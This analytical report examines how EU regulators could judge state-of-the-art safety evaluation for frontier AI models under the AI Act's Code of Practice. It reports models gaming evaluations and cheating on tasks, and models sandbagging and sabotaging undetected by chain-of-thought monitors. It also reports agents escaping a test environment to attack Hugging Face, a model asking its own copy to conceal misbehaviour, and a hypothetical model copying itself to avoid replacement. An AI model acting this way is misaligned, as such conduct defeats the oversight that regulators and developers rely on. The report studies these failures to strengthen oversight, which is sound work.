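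Regulators can also limit the cost by requiring expensive evaluations for only some models. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, reports that safety benchmarks for systemic risk are still in development. It recommends rigorous and costly evaluations only for models that reach a certain level of capability or that developers intend for high-risk uses.

The most serious objection seems to be slowness. Peer review can take a year, and a developer may release several models in that time. The memo also accepts expert opinion, which a dozen specialists can give within weeks, but this is weaker evidence than a reproduced experiment. Revising the Code every two years will not keep pace either. On artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Code's drafters asked the AI Office to supplement it with continuing guidance, which could announce changes in expectations between revisions.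 Without such guidance, a provider may not learn that the standard has changed until an official asks why it has not kept up.

### How the EU sets the standard for factories

EU environmental law already has a settled way of deciding which methods are good enough. The Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010, which covers large factories, power stations and intensive farms, requires regulators to base permits on "best available techniques". It defines these as the "most effective and advanced stage" that an industry's activities and working methods have reached, provided they are suitable in practice as a basis for permits.

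The Directive then defines each word. "Techniques" include a plant's equipment and the way an operator designs, builds, maintains, runs and closes the plant. They are "available" if they have been developed on a scale that lets the industry use them under economically and technically viable conditions, and if the operator can reasonably obtain them, even if no plant in the same country uses them yet. The "best" techniques are the most effective at protecting the environment as a whole.

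A Joint Research Centre bureau in Seville organises the expert work. National officials, companies and environmental groups exchange data from working plants, and the bureau drafts a reference document for each industry. A forum representing the same groups gives its opinion, and representatives of the member states vote. The Commission then publishes the core of the document as binding conclusions on best available techniques ("BAT conclusions").

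These conclusions include the range of emissions that plants achieve with the best techniques. A permit may not normally allow emissions above that range, although a regulator can make an exception where a plant's location or technical characteristics would make the cost disproportionate. The regulator has four years from publication to update the permit and ensure that the plant complies. So the owner of a cement works knows how much dust its chimney may emit and when the new limit will apply. The owner may choose any technique that meets the limit, because the Directive forbids regulators to prescribe a specific technology.

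The AI Office could give providers the same freedom of choice. Its register might specify the minimum share of an agreed set of test cases that a method for finding sandbagging should catch, and let the provider use either the detector or another method. The provider would have a clearer target, and the AI Office would not have to favour one laboratory's invention.

Environmental law is a good model for consulting widely and giving fair notice, but the rest of its process is harder to copy. Engineers can measure the dust from a chimney and compare it with data from hundreds of similar chimneys, whereas nobody knows the true rate of sandbagging among frontier models. The process is also slow. The legislators' stated aim was for the Commission to update each reference document within eight years. It also leaves out the newest ideas, because the Directive puts techniques that have not been commercially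 developed into a separate category of "emerging techniques", but the Code asks signatories to work at the forefront.

### How the EU sets the standard for data security

Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) relies on each organisation's judgement. An organisation that handles personal data must ensure "a level of security appropriate to the risk", taking into account the state of the art, the cost, the type of processing, and the likelihood and severity of harm. No EU bureau publishes the techniques organisations must match.

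Organisations may not notice when their measures go out of date. Euro Security's *The GDPR in the AI era* claims that German organisations wrote most of their security documentation between 2018 and 2022, and that much of it will probably fail the next audit because AI has changed the threats. That is a trade magazine's prediction rather than a measurement, but the problem is real, because nobody tells a company when its measures have become outdated.

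When a breach leads to a lawsuit, a court has to judge the security afterwards. In 2019, hackers broke into the computer systems of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and published personal data about more than six million people. One of them sued for compensation because she feared that somebody would misuse her data. The Bulgarian Supreme Administrative Court asked the EU's Court of Justice how to judge the agency's security, and the Court of Justice answered in December 2023 in case C-340/21.

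The Court held that a successful attack alone does not prove that the security measures were inappropriate. National judges must assess the specific measures against the risks of the particular processing. But the agency bears the burden of proving that its security was appropriate, because the GDPR makes the organisation that controls the data accountable for compliance. The Court added that an expert's report is not always necessary to prove this, nor always sufficient.

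The judgment does not settle who bears the burden of proof under the AI Act, because it concerned a compensation claim and rested on the GDPR's accountability rule. To fine an AI provider, the Commission will normally have to prove the infringement. But all providers, whether or not they are signatories, must be able to justify their methods, so one that cannot explain why it ignored a better test will be in a weak position.

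The burden of proof matters most where the evidence is poor. Suppose a provider used only fine-tuning to look for sandbagging, and the AI Office says it should have used the detector. If the provider bore the burden, it would have to show that a method that misses six sandbagging models out of twenty was good enough. Otherwise, the Commission would have to show that the detector was already state of the art when the provider ran its tests. Because there is little research on either method, whoever bears the burden would probably lose.

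### Who can shape the answer now

The AI Office has the most immediate influence, since it reads the providers' reports and can question them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) reports that it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Torchio and Goodger's *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (2025) urged the Office to recruit more technical experts and compared its capacity with that of the UK's AI Security Institute, which had 250 employees.

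The AI Office chairs the Signatory Taskforce, which brings together companies that have signed the Code. The Taskforce first met in January 2026, and its tasks include helping signatories apply the Code consistently and discussing technological developments. The memo presents it as a way to communicate the state of the art to providers. The Taskforce is a good place to learn what providers consider best practice, but if it alone decided what the forefront was, providers would again be setting their own standard.

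The Scientific Panel is closer to what the memo proposes. Under the Act, it helps develop tools and methods for evaluating general-purpose models, and it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model it suspects of posing a concrete risk at EU level. The Panel has 60 experts, and Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has said the Commission would use their recommendations and guide companies on how to evaluate their models. The Act does not expressly ask the Panel to settle disputes about the state of the art, which is why Eder and her colleagues want to formalise that role.

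The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC could provide a more authoritative answer. They share a technical committee on AI and write the EU's harmonised standards, which carry more legal weight than the Code. A harmonised standard for frontier models could replace the Code, but the Commission had not requested one when the Code was finished. Torchio and Goodger described both bodies as private entities and expected their AI Act standards to take up to three years. Consensus-based standards also tend to lag behind the forefront of the field.

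The EU courts make the final decision. A provider can challenge a Commission decision before the General Court and then appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice, and the judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. But on complex technical questions, EU judges usually ask whether the authority made a manifest error rather than decide for themselves which experts are right, so they would probably uphold a carefully reasoned choice by the AI Office. The case could also take years, during which providers would have to treat the AI Office's view as the working standard.

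### The Commission's powers and their first use

Since its enforcement powers began in August 2026, the Commission has been able to require providers to supply documents and information, and to evaluate a model itself if these are insufficient, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. It can also require a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports maximum fines of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

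The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and summaries of training data. The answers to the safety questions could give the AI Office its first side-by-side view of what leading providers do, although the questions were not a survey of the state of the art.

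Two incidents made the exercise more urgent. During tests in the summer, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. In October, Virkkunen disclosed that the AI Office had sent information requests to both companies. The Office had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

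Whether the Act covers such incidents is disputed. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of models that escape from a testing environment, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach. The doubt is understandable, because the Act defines a provider partly as one that places a model on the market, and a developer may test a model for months before doing so. Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The Code gives her view some support, since it requires signatories to evaluate models during development, but no court has confirmed it.

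On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about how many incidents had happened, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Virkkunen said that every company had answered the August requests and that the Commission was analysing the replies. She also admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, as ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. If those reports are right, a monitoring method could become inadequate even if no one has invented a better one.

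By early December 2026, the Commission had not publicly announced an evaluation of its own, a restriction on a model or a fine under these powers. On 2 December it sent requests to companies including Apple and Meta about apps that create fake nude images, but it did so under a different law, the Digital Services Act (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). Virkkunen has said that information requests always come first and that investigations may follow.

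The Future Society and other organisations want the Commission to go further. In November, they asked EU leaders to back the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Uuk, who also co-wrote the Oxford memo, summarises their argument that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, so the EU needs to be able to verify them. To carry out an evaluation, the Commission would have to choose its own tests for sandbagging and other dangers, and so decide in a real case which methods count as the state of the art.

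## What can the best current methods show about a frontier model?

The Commission has to know what the provider is claiming before it can choose its tests, because evidence for one safety claim may be useless for another. An inability claim, that the model cannot do the harm, needs tests in which skilled people tried hard to make the model do it and failed. A safeguard claim, that filters, monitoring or access limits would stop the harm, needs attacks on those safeguards by people at least as capable as the real attackers. An alignment claim, that the model would not try to do the harm, needs evidence of how the model behaves when it could do harm and has no sign that anyone is checking.

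Claims that a model is unable to cause a given harm are the easiest to support, but developers can make fewer of them about the strongest models. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, can with the right tools find unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 classed the model as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical or biological weapons, but not novel ones. For these harms, both companies have to rely on safeguards and alignment instead.

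### What a clean test proves

Suppose testers give a model *n* tasks and it never does the dangerous thing. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find an upper limit on *p* with 95% confidence, the testers solve (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives the largest *p* that would still produce a clean run one time in twenty. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small *p* the limit is close to 3/*n*.

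Three hundred trials without a failure leave open a failure rate of up to 1%. Lowering that upper bound to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, and a single failure raises the bound to roughly 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials. Such small rates matter because people use these models so much. If customers give a model ten million tasks a day, a failure rate of one in a million means ten failures a day.

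Published tests are much smaller than that. OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from Codex, its coding tool. Some tasks were flagged, but even if none had been, the result would have ruled out only failure rates above about one in 18,000.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Testers who run a hundred scenarios thirty thousand times each have three million results, but if the scenario determines whether the model misbehaves, they have tested only a hundred situations and the bound is closer to 3%. The formula further assumes that the testers notice every failure. If they catch half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

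The trials must also be representative of real use, as a random sample is of a population. This assumption fails for deliberate misuse, because a criminal keeps trying requests until one works and then uses it again. A filter that fails on one random request in a million may therefore fail every time for him.

### Can the model do it?

To show that a model lacks an ability, a provider needs a test for that ability. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) looked for such tests in six public benchmarks, the standard question sets on which developers report scores. They used a language model to sort 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities and tendencies that the Code lists as sources of systemic risk. Experts also labelled 597 of the questions by hand. Agreement between the model's labels and theirs had a kappa score of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, where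 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Systemic risk in the Code | Questions with some bearing on it | Share of all questions | Questions on the dangerous ability itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on persuading or deceiving |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 |
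| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | None on evading oversight, self-replication or AI research |

Even the high figure for manipulation means little, because most of it comes from exam questions on which a wrong answer counts as a "hallucination", a false statement that the model presents as fact. Nearly all the questions under loss of control concern misalignment, and most of those are philosophy exam questions about ethical theories. A model could answer them all correctly and still disable its own monitoring.

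The study left out coding benchmarks and providers' private tests for dangerous capabilities. It therefore shows that public benchmarks are not enough, as Prandi and colleagues also conclude, but it does not rule out better tests. A signatory that declared two models "similarly safe" after comparing them on these six benchmarks would have learned almost nothing about loss of control.

Purpose-built tests are more informative, but they are becoming harder to interpret. One well-known test comes from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and then calculates its "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time.

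In June 2026 METR (2026) tried this on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

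- Counting them as failures gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure.

None of these treatments is clearly right. A model that cheats on a twenty-hour task may also have been able to do it honestly, so scoring the attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability. Scoring it as a success credits the model with engineering it never did. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

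METR regarded none of the numbers as robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, because the long-term trend and scores that OpenAI had shared from other benchmarks suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This is a reasonable inference from what similar models can do, but it would be least reliable for a model that broke the trend.

The same kind of reasoning supports part of Anthropic's case for Opus 5.5. Anthropic judged that the model could not help with novel weapons at the level its policy is concerned with, partly because it differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and kept several of the weaknesses that had ruled that model out. On AI research, the company found the model "far from substituting" for its scientists. METR (2026) examined the same question from outside, with ten working days and five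 tasks, and did not try to verify whether the model crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

Tests can also become too easy to support an inability claim. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi complained that an earlier Anthropic model's autonomy evaluations were "fully saturated", meaning that the model scored so near the top that they could no longer show how capable it was.

Low scores may also reflect poor elicitation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than it will have after release, and no number of clean trials corrects for that.

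### Would the safeguards stop it?

A jailbreak is a request worded to get past a model's refusals. OpenAI reports that Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company re-ran attacks that had worked in earlier rounds of testing, then ran new ones with its latest automated systems. The re-runs show that OpenAI has fixed the weaknesses it knew about. The new attacks are better evidence, but they can reveal only weaknesses that OpenAI's own attackers can find.

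Anthropic found no critical-severity jailbreak for the cyber safeguards on Opus 5.5. It still chose a temporarily wider safety margin while it works to reduce the number of harmless requests its filters block by mistake. This seems sensible given that Anthropic doesn't know how good the best attackers are. The filters also matter more for this model because, when Anthropic tested it as a coding and computer-use agent without its production safeguards, it refused malicious security requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

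In older industries, engineers learn the limits of a safety device from years of use. Ziosi and colleagues note that many controls for frontier AI are recent and some have no sustained record in real conditions, so nobody can state their reliability with the same confidence.

Safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour rely heavily on a monitor, usually another AI model, that checks its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. The evidence on this safeguard is worse for Astra than for its predecessor. OpenAI found that Astra is better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag (deliberately underperform) in evaluations without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI saw no sign that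 Astra was hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text, and takes this to suggest that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

The trade publication Forkast reported that a measure of how far a model can control its own reasoning text rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra. Forkast links the less readable reasoning to Astra's design, which passes information repeatedly through the same internal layers. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they mainly feared the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning.

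OpenAI has extended its monitoring to all external use of Astra that involves tools, which takes significant computing power, but the company now learns less from the model's written reasoning.

Astra's ability to sandbag undetected also weakens any claim that it lacks a capability. OpenAI replies that it had instructed Astra to evade detection, so the experiment shows that the model can do this when told to, not that it tends to. The distinction is fair, but it makes the inability claim depend on an alignment claim, that Astra won't sandbag unless told to.

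### Would the model try?

The most careful public attempt to measure and reduce such behaviour is *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published in September 2025 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. The researchers measured "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming on a test. They then trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a set of written principles against scheming and reason about them before acting. Across 26 evaluations with more than 180 test environments, all quite unlike the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

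The researchers could not rule out that the thirtyfold reduction came partly from the models recognising that they were being tested. The models' chains of thought often showed this recognition, and the researchers found causal evidence that it reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them. They also tried the training on a model into which they had deliberately trained a hidden goal. The training largely stopped the model from pursuing the goal, but further adversarial testing still turned up misbehaviour.

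Evaluation awareness makes the "representative" condition hard to meet. Suppose a model behaves well in 3,000 trials, which by the formula suggests a failure rate below 0.1%. If it recognised 2,900 of them as tests and would have behaved well in those whatever its tendencies, only the other 100 provide information about real use, and the bound rises to 3%. If the testers cannot tell which trials the model recognised, they cannot calculate a bound. Running more trials of the same kind does not help, because the model will recognise those as well.

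METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, and learned from OpenAI that the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR still found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents, because a developer that catches and reports open misbehaviour would probably also catch worse. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

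A similar pattern appeared less than three months later. In the simulation with Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol had. OpenAI interprets this as better alignment, which it had sought by changing both the training data and the grading of the model's behaviour. But suppose the older model misbehaved 100 times and the monitors caught 80 cases, while the newer one drew 40 flags. If the monitors still catch 80% of cases, the newer model misbehaved 50 times, but if they now catch only 40%, it misbehaved 100 times and has not improved. Because OpenAI also found that Astra is harder to monitor, it is difficult to tell from the flags alone which is the case.

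Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model achieved the best scores of any model to date on the company's automated behavioural audit, which runs a model through thousands of simulated scenarios. The model was much less likely than its recent predecessors to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it had been given. Anthropic had also added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents to its alignment tests, but acknowledged that the testing "still has limits".

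Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" when it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 at the start of September 2026, even though its alignment tests had made that risk look smaller. It cited greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, and it kept the rating for Opus 5.5.

### When the test itself gets out

The best-known of the summer's incidents is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking ability of its agents, models that act on a computer for many steps without supervision, in an environment meant to isolate them. According to METR's investigation, published in August, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the main motive was to understand how the evaluation was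 scored.

Testers usually treat a dangerous-capability evaluation as a safe substitute for a real attack, but this one became a real attack. It ran from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. A developer that takes a week to connect its test to a break-in elsewhere cannot be confident that its earlier tests were contained.

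The 1,200 agents in this incident do not count as 1,200 independent trials, because they exchanged messages and influenced one another's decisions. Their behaviour was also unrepresentative of ordinary use, since they had been set a hacking task and their interest in the scoring would make little sense outside a test. The attack is therefore strong evidence of what the agents could do, but much weaker evidence of how they would behave in everyday work, such as helping an accountant with a spreadsheet.

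There is no easy fix, because realism conflicts with containment. Developers learn more about what customers or criminals could get from a model by testing it with live internet access and ordinary software, but the model can then do more damage if it misbehaves. A sealed environment is safer, but easier for the model to recognise as a test. OpenAI has since tightened the isolation of its internal systems, monitored the full record of its models' work in them, and required models to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use.

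### Combining the claims

No single claim is secure, so developers combine several. The fullest published example is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which centres on Mythos 5 and a second model. Anthropic argues that its models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities and "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that appears across many situations but has gone unnoticed. It also argues that, even if such misalignment existed, its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. For the claim about unnoticed misalignment, it draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, a review of how it trained these models, and its alignment tests.

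Layered arguments like this are stronger than any one layer if the layers fail independently. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is secretly misaligned, a 10% chance that it has a dangerous ability that the tests missed, and a 40% chance that the safeguards fail. If these are independent, the chance of all three is 0.2%. But a misaligned model that recognises tests might also hide its abilities and evade its monitors. If misalignment raised the other two chances to 80% each, the combined chance would be 3.2%, sixteen times as high. The strength of the argument therefore depends largely on how correlated the failures are, which nobody has measured.

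Anthropic acknowledges that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that relevant abilities may change suddenly as models grow, that evaluation awareness may be more common than it thinks, and that some misalignment may appear only in circumstances that are hard to find. Any of these would undermine its evidence, and a good test score could not reveal the problem.

Other experts have similar doubts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Ziosi and colleagues add that a capability test measures what a model can do but cannot by itself express a risk. Assessing the risk also requires modelling how the capability would lead to harm, which they describe as "nascent" for frontier AI compared with practice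 in other safety-critical industries.

Ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, offers a simple example of the modelling. Suppose 100 criminal gangs each attack 20 small firms a year and succeed 5% of the time, for a total of 100 successful attacks. If an AI model lets each gang attack 40 firms and raises the success rate to 8%, the total becomes 320. A benchmark might show that the model writes convincing phishing emails, but analysts still have to estimate the 40 firms and the 8% from experiments, incident reports or expert opinion. They can at least start from past attacks when modelling ransomware, but Ziosi and colleagues note that there are no relevant historical data for loss of control.

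Outside testers could supply some of the missing checks, but their position is weak. Ziosi and her co-authors cite research showing that testers who see only a model's outputs detect fewer risks than those with deeper access. METR saw more than most outsiders do, including the raw chain of thought of GPT-5.6 Sol and reports of internal incidents. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that rested on confidential information, although METR reports that the company's review changed none of its conclusions. METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight. It also argued that traditional testing before release cannot establish whether a model is merely getting better at evading its monitors, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

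Even so, the methods are improving. A framework from Ziosi and colleagues breaks an attack into steps, estimates how well attackers do without AI, uses benchmarks to approximate the difference a model makes, and combines the results into an overall estimate. Researchers have already applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Anthropic has used real incidents as test scenarios, and OpenAI has run a simulation with its own employees' coding tasks. Both approaches make tests look more like ordinary work, which should make them harder for a model to recognise as tests.

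The most representative evidence comes from real use, because it covers the tasks that customers set. A developer that monitors millions of these tasks can get a far larger sample than any laboratory test provides, but the sample is useful only if the monitors catch the failures. The developer can collect this evidence only after releasing the model.

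## May a provider deploy under the Code if it cannot show that the risk is acceptable?

The most representative evidence about a model comes only after release, so a provider must decide whether to release it on weaker evidence. The Code of Practice sets two tests for signatories. Commitment 3 requires them to analyse each systemic risk with methods that are at least state of the art. Commitment 4 requires them to determine whether the risks are acceptable, and to go ahead only if they are. A signatory with excellent evaluations can pass the first test but still fail the second if those evaluations reveal a clear danger. It is less clear whether a signatory may go ahead when its evaluations leave it unsure if the risks are acceptable.

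Suppose a signatory has built Heron, a model that can run a company's computer systems for days without supervision, renting servers, installing software and repairing whatever breaks. In 6,000 test runs, Heron had a chance to switch off its monitoring, copy itself to another machine or ignore an order to stop, and it never did any of these. But in 4,500 of those runs it wrote in its reasoning that the situation might be a test, and nobody knows whether it behaved well for that reason. The signatory must now assess the risk of loss of control, which the Code describes as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

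### Tiers and scenarios

Measure 4.1 requires signatories to set out in their Framework how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For each risk they define "systemic risk tiers", which are levels of danger based on what a model can do. They may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. The tiers must be measurable, and there must be at least one that the model has not reached. Where tiers do not suit a risk, a signatory may use another kind of criterion, except for the four risks the Code names, which include loss of control.

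Heron's provider might define three tiers for loss of control. In Tier 1, a model needs a person's help at least once an hour. In Tier 2, it can work for days unaided. In Tier 3, it can also set itself up on an outsider's machines and keep running after its owner tries to shut it down. Heron is in Tier 2. The Framework must describe the safeguards each tier requires and give the provider's estimate of when it will build a model beyond the highest tier reached so far. Suppose that for Tier 2 the provider promises continuous monitoring, and evidence that the model attempts something forbidden in fewer than one run in 1,000.

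The provider must also write scenarios in which the harm could happen and model how they would unfold. In one scenario, Heron manages a hospital group's servers, learns that the hospitals will replace it next week, copies itself to a rented machine and keeps its passwords.

Finally, the provider must justify how its criteria ensure that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. The overall risk can be much higher than each individual risk. If each of the four named risks had a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and they were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be nearly 4%.

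The Code does not specify how much risk is acceptable, so the limit of one in 1,000 is the provider's own. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) found a similar problem in more than 40 regulatory documents, which set detailed requirements for the structure of a risk assessment but gave too little practical guidance on carrying one out.

### The safety margin

Signatories must apply their criteria with a safety margin, so a model must do better than the criteria strictly require. The margin must suit the risk and allow for three kinds of uncertainty. The danger may change, for example because the model becomes more capable after the assessment. The assessment may be wrong, because testers did not bring out everything the model can do or because similar assessments have been inaccurate before. The safeguards may fail, because someone bypasses them or switches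 them off.

By the formula for clean tests, 6,000 runs without a failure put Heron's failure rate below about 0.05% (3 divided by 6,000), half the provider's limit. If the provider counts only the 1,500 runs in which Heron did not mention a test, the bound rises to 0.2%, twice the limit. Heron may also have recognised some tests without mentioning it, so even 0.2% may be too low, and the runs may not support any usable bound.

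How a provider combines its results can matter as much. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) grouped 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four named risks and scored 18 models. Scores fell by 14 to 37 points when it used the worst case instead of the average. Even the smallest of those falls would take a model that averaged 80 down to 66, below a required score of 70. The Code leaves the choice open, but the worst case seems the better guide where a single failure could cause a disaster.

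### The decision to proceed

Under Measure 4.2, signatories may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". The rule therefore also applies to a model that the provider keeps for its own engineers. This matters for loss of control, because a model can escape from a laboratory as well as from a customer's network.

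If the signatory has not determined that the risks are acceptable, or can foresee that it will soon be unable to, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again before it proceeds. The same duties therefore apply whether the signatory has found the risk unacceptable or has reached no conclusion, so it cannot release Heron on the ground that nobody has shown the model to be dangerous. METR (2025) likewise outlines a process in which providers set margins according to their uncertainty and go ahead only when they deem the risk acceptable.

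Measure 7.2 requires the provider to explain in detail in its Model Report why the risks are acceptable. The report must give details of the safety margins and describe how the provider made its decision and whether outsiders influenced it. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For Heron, these might include a research finding that similar models misbehave once they no longer detect signs of a test, or a month in which the monitors miss more than a tenth of the incidents that engineers plant to check them.

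The AI Office does not approve any of this in advance. It must normally receive the report by the day of release. If it considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the full report may follow up to 15 business days later, as long as the signatory promptly sends an interim report containing the justification. The signatory must finalise the Framework at least two weeks before release and send it to the AI Office within five business days of finalising it, so the AI Office may have had the criteria for only about a week when the model is released.

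In one recital in Zacherl's copy of the Code, signatories recognise the "important role" of the precautionary principle, particularly where "the lack or quality of scientific data does not yet permit a complete assessment". That describes Heron well. But the only consequence the recital states is that signatories should consider, when identifying risks, how fast models are improving and spreading. It contains no instruction to hold a model back because its assessment is incomplete.

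### Ways to proceed on weak evidence

The simplest option for Heron's provider is to change its own criteria. If the Framework allowed one forbidden attempt in 200 runs instead of one in 1,000, the bound of 0.2% would fall well within the limit. The provider would have to log the change and explain how the looser limit still ensures acceptable risk, but it would also be the first to judge that explanation. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that giving providers extensive discretion could weaken the constraints on AI agents.

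The provider could also express the risk in words, and write "unlikely" whether it meant 0.05%, 0.2% or a guess. The requirement that tiers be measurable does little to prevent this, because a tier may be defined by capability alone. The provider can measure that Heron is in Tier 2 and still have only the word "unlikely" to support its conclusion that the risk in Tier 2 is acceptable.

Another route is to compare Heron with an older model. Under Appendix 2, a model may count as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions in comparison with a reference model:

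- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
- The new model scores no higher, beyond a negligible margin, on quick benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities.
- The provider knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that it has increased.

A similarly safe model is exempt from external evaluation and from some reporting duties. The provider must still determine whether the model's risk is acceptable, but can base much of that determination on the comparison.

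The reference model must either have been through the Code's full process or have reached the market before the Code was published in July 2025. In both cases, the signatory must know enough about the model and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A provider can therefore compare a new model with an older one even if nobody determined that the older model's risks were acceptable.

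This route would help Heron's successors but not Heron itself, whose scores would far exceed those of a model from early 2025. Once the provider has accepted Heron's risk and sent the AI Office its report, a later model with the same scores can count as similarly safe, even if the evidence about Heron was thin. A provider that cannot tell how either model behaves outside tests can also easily meet the third condition, because it will not know of any difference between them. The Code partly corrects for this by requiring a sufficiently wide safety margin in the comparison.

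Providers may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk, so risk could build up gradually over successive models. If each of ten successive models were 3% riskier than the one before, the last would be about 34% riskier than the starting point. Appendix 2 seems to prevent this, because a reference model marketed since the Code's publication must have completed the full process, and a model that skipped parts of the process because it was compared with an earlier model arguably has not.

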